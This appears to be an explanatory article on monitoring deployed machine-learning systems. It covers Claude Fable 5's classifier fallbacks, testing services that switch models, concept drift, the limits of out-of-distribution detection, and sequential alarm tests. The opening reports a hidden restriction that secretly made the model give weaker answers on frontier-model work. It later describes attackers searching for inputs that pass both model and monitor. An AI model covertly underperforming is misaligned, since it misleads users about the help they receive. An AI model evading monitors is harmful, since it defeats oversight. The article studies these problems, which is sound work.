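Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users could not see. The model would still answer requests about developing frontier language models, such as requests to design the systems used to train them, but less effectively. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards.

The original system card, quoted in Willison's (2026) *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, listed three ways Anthropic could apply the restriction: changing the user's prompt, altering the values inside the network during processing (steering vectors), or training a small set of additional weights (parameter-efficient fine-tuning). Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, which includes all affected requests, not only false alarms.

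Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the hidden loss of access "appalling". Critics argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

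Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard for ways around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

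Disclosure had a drawback, since Anthropic warned that some users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. But a user who sees a false alarm can rephrase the request or report the mistake, while someone who receives a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that the model is bad at the task.

### How users and developers learn of a switch

Anthropic's apps show a notice when the model switches and a label for which model answered. The conversation stays on the fallback model until the user changes it back. Changing back may not help, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation and can trigger the classifiers again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

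The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Text that the user never typed can therefore cause a switch, even when the user's question is harmless.

Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to set up the fallback themselves. Without it, a flagged request returns a refusal. The refusal carries code 200, the standard web code for success, so a program that checks only for error codes will miss it.

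Even with the fallback set up, a switch is easy to overlook. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, an Anthropic guide for developers, explain that a marker normally shows where one model's text ends and the other's begins. There are two cases in which a program that watches for markers as the text arrives will see none:

- The classifiers block Fable 5 before it has produced any text, so the response starts with the fallback model.
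- An earlier message in the conversation caused a switch, so the new message goes directly to the fallback model.

In both cases, the usage record at the end of each response shows which models ran, so Bricken and colleagues recommend checking it every time. Developers who log only the model they requested will attribute answers from Opus to Fable 5.

Both models can also contribute to a single piece of work. If the classifiers interrupt Fable 5 partway through an answer, Opus can continue from the unfinished text. When several agents share a task, only the agent whose request was flagged switches models. If the alternative model is overloaded, the fallback fails and the API returns a refusal with the name of the model that the developer should try directly.

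### The scheme in October 2026

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and extended the scheme to two newer Opus models. The table shows which model may answer a flagged request, depending on the topic and the model the user chose. It combines information from Anthropic's help page on Fable and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Chosen model | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier model development | Distillation |
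|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Opus 5 is therefore an alternative model for some requests and a primary model with its own fallback for others. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it switches to its fallback on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 does. Its check starts with a probe that runs on every request. As in a cascade of monitors, only suspicious requests go on to further checks.

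### Testing a service that switches models

A test of a service that switches between models measures a mix of them, and the mix can change from one run to the next. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, by thezvi, quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who found the GPT-5 router somewhat arbitrary and said it treated one of his problems as easy about two-thirds of the time. If each choice were independent, two people who each submitted that problem once would have about a 44 percent chance of getting different models.

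If the fast model solves such problems 40 percent of the time and the reasoning model 90 percent, the service would solve about 57 percent, which is not the success rate of either model. If the router broke and sent every problem to the fast model, the service's score would fall to 40 percent even though neither model had changed.

Fable 5's test results depend on the topic and the settings. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests with the fallback off, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. With the fallback on, it scores close to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity. Both results are correct for the product, but neither measures what the underlying model can do. Anthropic therefore specifies in the system card whether each test used Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5.

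An unannounced switch can also make a developer's own monitor less reliable. A monitor that has learned one model's errors may be worse at recognising another's, as happened with the robot monitor ReAP. A threshold chosen for Fable 5's answers is also not guaranteed to work for answers from Opus.

Testers can avoid some of these problems by using an API with the fallback off, or by recording which model produced each answer and reporting each model's results separately. They also need to keep the full conversation, including files and search results, because any of it may have caused the switch. These steps would not have revealed Fable 5's original hidden restriction, because Fable 5 still produced the answers and the records would have correctly named it.

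## Which errors can a runtime monitor not detect?

A monitor can detect an error only if something it measures differs when the model is wrong. A more sensitive monitor can detect fainter signs of error, but some errors leave no sign in the data it receives.

### Same inputs, different right answers

Concept drift is a change in the relation between an input and its right answer. Suppose a bank's model approves small card payments at petrol stations because they have nearly always been genuine. Criminals then start using stolen cards at the same stations, for the same amounts and at the same times of day. The payments look as they did before, but many of the approvals are now wrong.

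A monitor that reads only the payments and the model's outputs cannot tell whether these purchases are genuine or fraudulent. If it flags 5 percent of them when they are genuine, it also flags 5 percent when they are fraudulent. Its catch rate equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5, and collecting more unlabeled payments does not help.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added artificial drift to a data set of about 590,000 transactions. A combination of signals that need no labels detected the drift in every test where the inputs changed, but missed it when only the relation between inputs and fraud changed. The miss follows from how the test was built, so it illustrates the limit but doesn't show how often real fraud escapes detection this way. Criminals may copy genuine payments imperfectly, leaving differences that a monitor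 could detect.

### Which assumptions make errors visible again?

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this limit. Even if engineers know the exact distributions of the labelled training data and the new, unlabelled inputs, they can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new inputs only if those distributions and their assumptions about the change allow just one possible p(y|x), the probability of each label y given an input x.

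Covariate shift and label shift are two common assumptions about how data changes after training. Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes, and the inputs stay within the range the training data covered. Under label shift, some classes become more common, but each class looks as it did before (p(x|y) stays the same).

The two assumptions can lead to different answers from the same data. The table uses invented numbers for a model that blocks every unusual payment and approves every ordinary one.

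| Per 1,000 payments | Before | After, under covariate shift | After, under label shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unusual payments | 180 | 340 | 340 |
| Fraud among them | 90 | 170 | 270 |
| Ordinary payments | 820 | 660 | 660 |
| Fraud among them | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 178 | 100 |

Without labels, the bank sees only how many payments are unusual and how many are ordinary. These counts are the same in the last two columns, but the error rate rises to 17.8 percent in one and stays at 10 percent in the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift.

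Their own method works well when confidence falls along with accuracy. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate on the new data. For example, if the error rate was 8 percent on the labelled examples and 15 percent of new inputs score below the threshold, the estimate is 15 percent. In tests on many image and text data sets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. For the petrol-station fraud, however, the estimate would not change.

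Another method, D3M, uses disagreement to detect harmful shifts without labels while ignoring harmless ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives statistical guarantees for D3M under certain assumptions, but reports that the method's detection rate varied more from run to run than engineers would want.

Engineers can also look for hidden weaknesses before deployment. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) fits equations to the process that produces the data, then strengthens or weakens one relation at a time and tests the model on the simulated results. The breaking point is the size of the change at which the model's performance becomes unacceptable, for example when a relation is 35 percent weaker. On survey data about mental health in the technology industry, the method exposed weaknesses that standard statistical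 monitors did not show. Engineers can use the results to choose which relations to check with fresh labels, but the method covers only the changes they simulate.

### Is out-of-distribution detection learnable?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a detector trained only on familiar inputs can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. They call the task learnable if a single training method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the setting allows.

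A detector cannot succeed if the setting allows every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because in some combinations the two overlap. Suppose 10 percent of runway images and 50 percent of road images are so foggy that nobody could tell them apart. Accepting foggy images lets through half of the road images, while rejecting them discards a tenth of the runway images. If both mistakes count equally, accepting is better when roads make up less than a sixth of all images. However many training images there are, they show only runways, so the detector cannot learn from them how common road images are or what roads look like.

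A detector can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap, because a new image that falls between the training images could be a familiar kind that the sample missed or an unfamiliar kind. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that no method can tell the two apart for every non-overlapping combination, even if the detector can be arbitrarily complex. The table combines their results with those of Fang and colleagues.

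| Setting | Learnable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination allowed | No | Some familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap |
| No overlap, but no other restriction | No | Any training set fits too many combinations |
| No overlap, and a finite number of possible inputs | Yes, with a flexible enough model | Enough examples eventually show every familiar input that matters |
| A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | The detector can accept only inputs close to a training example |
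| A finite number of possible training distributions | Only if, for each one, a single detector is nearly the best for familiar inputs and for every kind of unfamiliar input | The detector then needs no information about which kind will occur |

The third row is of little practical use. The number of possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels is finite, but it is about 10^7,398, so no training set could cover enough of them without further assumptions.

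A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar images is more helpful. If every unfamiliar image lies more than 5 units from every familiar one, a detector that accepts only images within 5 units of a training example never accepts an unfamiliar image. It raises many false alarms at first, but fewer as training examples fill in the familiar region. Fang and colleagues note that Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector works in this setting if the inputs are also bounded.

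That may help explain why detectors do well on images very different from the training set and badly on similar ones. Fang and colleagues warn that telling similar sets apart, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, may be impossible to learn if they overlap. But the theory does not prove that overlap caused any particular detector's failures. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties that the worst cases lack.

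Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for the AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so changing the metric does not remove the problem. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss the model's errors on familiar inputs.

### Blind spots that the model and monitor share

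A monitor can also miss an error because it relies on the same misleading information as the model. If a network produces identical internal values for a wet taxiway and a runway, a monitor that reads only those values must give both the same score. The original image or a radio navigation signal may still contain information that distinguishes the two.

Some monitors depend on the model's own probabilities. Confidence-Based Performance Estimation, a method from the monitoring company NannyML, uses them to estimate accuracy. In the petrol-station case, the model's average confidence could stay at 0.95 while the true accuracy fell to 80 percent. Solozobov points out that the method needs calibrated probabilities, but concept drift is likely to ruin the calibration, and the method then tends to overestimate performance.

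Mistaken labels are harder to notice. On some runways, aircraft may taxi over the first stretch of paving but may not land on it. If the people who labelled the training images marked that stretch as part of the landing area, the network learns to include it, and a monitor trained to tell right outputs from wrong ones using those labels learns to accept the result. Tests that use the same labels count both as correct, so the monitor could miss every one of these errors and still have a measured miss rate of zero. Comparing the network's output with the airport's survey data would help, but adding monitors trained on the same labels would not, because they would learn the same mistake.

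*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, found that methods requiring expert labels assumed those labels were always correct. It also describes a monitor that used the training data as its baseline, so its accuracy relied heavily on the quality of that data. If corrupted images are common in such a baseline, the monitor treats them as normal.

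### Decisions that hide their own errors

A system's decisions can keep it from receiving the labels that would reveal its errors. A bank learns that it approved a fraudulent payment when the customer disputes it, but a blocked payment never takes place, so the bank may not find out whether it was genuine. In the "before" column of the fraud table, the bank would learn of 10 errors among 820 approvals, an error rate of 1.2 percent. It would miss the 90 genuine payments it blocked, which bring the true error rate across all payments to 10 percent.

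*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls this endogenous censoring and considers audits as a way to obtain some of the missing labels. If the bank picked 18 of the 180 blocked payments at random and phoned the customers, about 9 would confirm that their payment was genuine, and the bank could estimate that it had wrongly blocked about 90 in total.

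When a system switches models, engineers cannot count false alarms unless someone checks the primary model's rejected answers. In medicine, a correct warning can look like a false alarm if doctors treat the patient and the predicted illness never develops.

### Inputs designed to pass both model and monitor

Most tests measure how often a monitor catches errors that occur by accident. An attacker can instead search for inputs that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts. If a monitor catches 95 percent of ordinary errors, the attacker needs only one of the remaining 5 percent. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the attacker has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts could do better.

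Guarantees from calibration data do not cover this case, because an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that are exceptions.

Solozobov distinguishes two attacks on fraud-detection systems. In evasion, fraudsters change their methods but keep payments looking normal, which defeats monitors that read only the inputs. Poisoning corrupts what the model learns, and late labels make it harder for label-based monitors to detect. Adding a second monitor that uses different evidence makes an attack more difficult, but an attacker who can test inputs against the whole system can look for ones that pass every check. Checking with a source the attacker doesn't control, such as by phoning the cardholder, is a stronger defence.

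Research on monitoring has paid little attention to security and privacy attacks. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, these attacks made up 5 percent or less of the reasons that studies gave for monitoring.

### How a slow rise in errors becomes visible

Engineers can't tell from a single wrong decision whether the error rate has risen from 10 to 12 percent. They need many labelled outputs and a test they can repeat without too many false alarms. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every week, would have a 93 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

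A sequential test limits false alarms over the whole period. One type, known as testing by betting, works like a gambler who bets that the error rate is above its limit, here 10 percent:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Double the wealth after each wrong output, and multiply it by 8/9 after each right one.
3. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

The bet is fair at an error rate of exactly 10 percent, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 times the starting stake is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. If the error rate is 20 percent from the start, the alarm takes about 70 labelled outputs. Detecting a rise to 12 percent requires smaller bets and about 1,400 labelled outputs.

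*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses this approach to monitor a model's risk. The method controls false alarms and, under some conditions, limits how long detection takes.

The delay grows if the model works well for a long time first, because the gambler loses wealth during that time. In this example, after 1,000 labels at a 10 percent error rate, the wealth would typically be so small that detecting a rise to 20 percent would take about 890 further labels instead of 70. Restarting the test would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

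Some newer tests, called conformal test martingales, have a similar weakness. They gather evidence of a shift from how unusual each new score is compared with all earlier ones. After a shift, the new scores join the comparison group, so later ones begin to look normal. A variant avoids this by comparing every score with a fixed reference set, but *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) found that the variant's median detection delay was still roughly nine times as long when the shift came after 4,000 normal samples.

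Averages also respond slowly when errors increase. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the average risk since deployment has risen too far. Suppose a model has a 5 percent error rate on its first 1,000 inputs and a 20 percent error rate after that. Its overall error rate passes 8 percent only after another 250 inputs.

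An alarm is more useful if it indicates what has changed. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes in the mix of inputs, so they need not trigger an alarm. When a change is harmful, it distinguishes concept drift from inputs that are too far outside the earlier range for it to adapt to.

### Late labels and small groups

The wait for labels can be much longer than the test. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments a day and its error rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent. The test requires 70 payments, which arrive in under two hours. But if each label takes 60 days, the bank makes about 6,000 extra wrong decisions before the first relevant label arrives. In regulated companies, checks on new software add to the delay, and Solozobov reports that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or more.

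Late labels can also be misleading. If customers report fraud within a week but the bank waits 60 days before treating a payment as genuine, the first labels to arrive are all fraud. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* explains that an estimate based on late labels is biased if the delay depends on the label or the model's decision, and is otherwise only out of date.

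*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) warns that an overall error rate can hide a serious failure in a small group. If 2 percent of payments come from a new app and the model's error rate on them jumps from 10 to 60 percent, the overall rate rises only from 10 to 11 percent. Detecting that increase would take about 5,500 labels, whereas a test on the app's payments alone would need only a handful. But engineers have to choose the right group in advance, and testing many groups produces more false alarms.

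There is little evidence of how well such monitoring works in real use. Nearly half of the studies reviewed by Naveed and colleagues used methods that need no labels, which makes them easier to deploy, but they can fail to detect concept drift. Only about 13 percent of the studies evaluated their methods in industry, and 24 percent proposed a solution without evaluating it. The review excluded studies of large language models.

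### What it takes to detect each kind of error

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to reveal each kind of error. An independent source is a measurement, record or person that does not rely on the model, its training data or its labels.

| Kind of error | Least evidence needed | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Error on an input very different from the training data | One input | The monitor's features must preserve the difference |
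| Error similar to ones the monitor has learned | One input | The model must still fail in the same way |
| More errors because the inputs slowly change in appearance | Many inputs | Labels are necessary to confirm that errors have increased |
| More errors while the inputs look the same | Many labelled inputs | The alarm cannot come before the labels |
| Failure in a small group | Labelled inputs from that group | Engineers must test the group separately |
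| Correct outputs that the system wrongly rejects | Labels for a random sample of rejected outputs | Someone must check outputs that the system did not use |
| Error caused by mistaken labels or a mistaken specification | Independent source | Tests with the same labels count the error as correct |
| Single confident error that looks like a correct output to every monitor | Independent source | The source must answer before the system acts |
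| Error from an input designed to pass the model and its monitors | Independent source | The attacker must not control the source |
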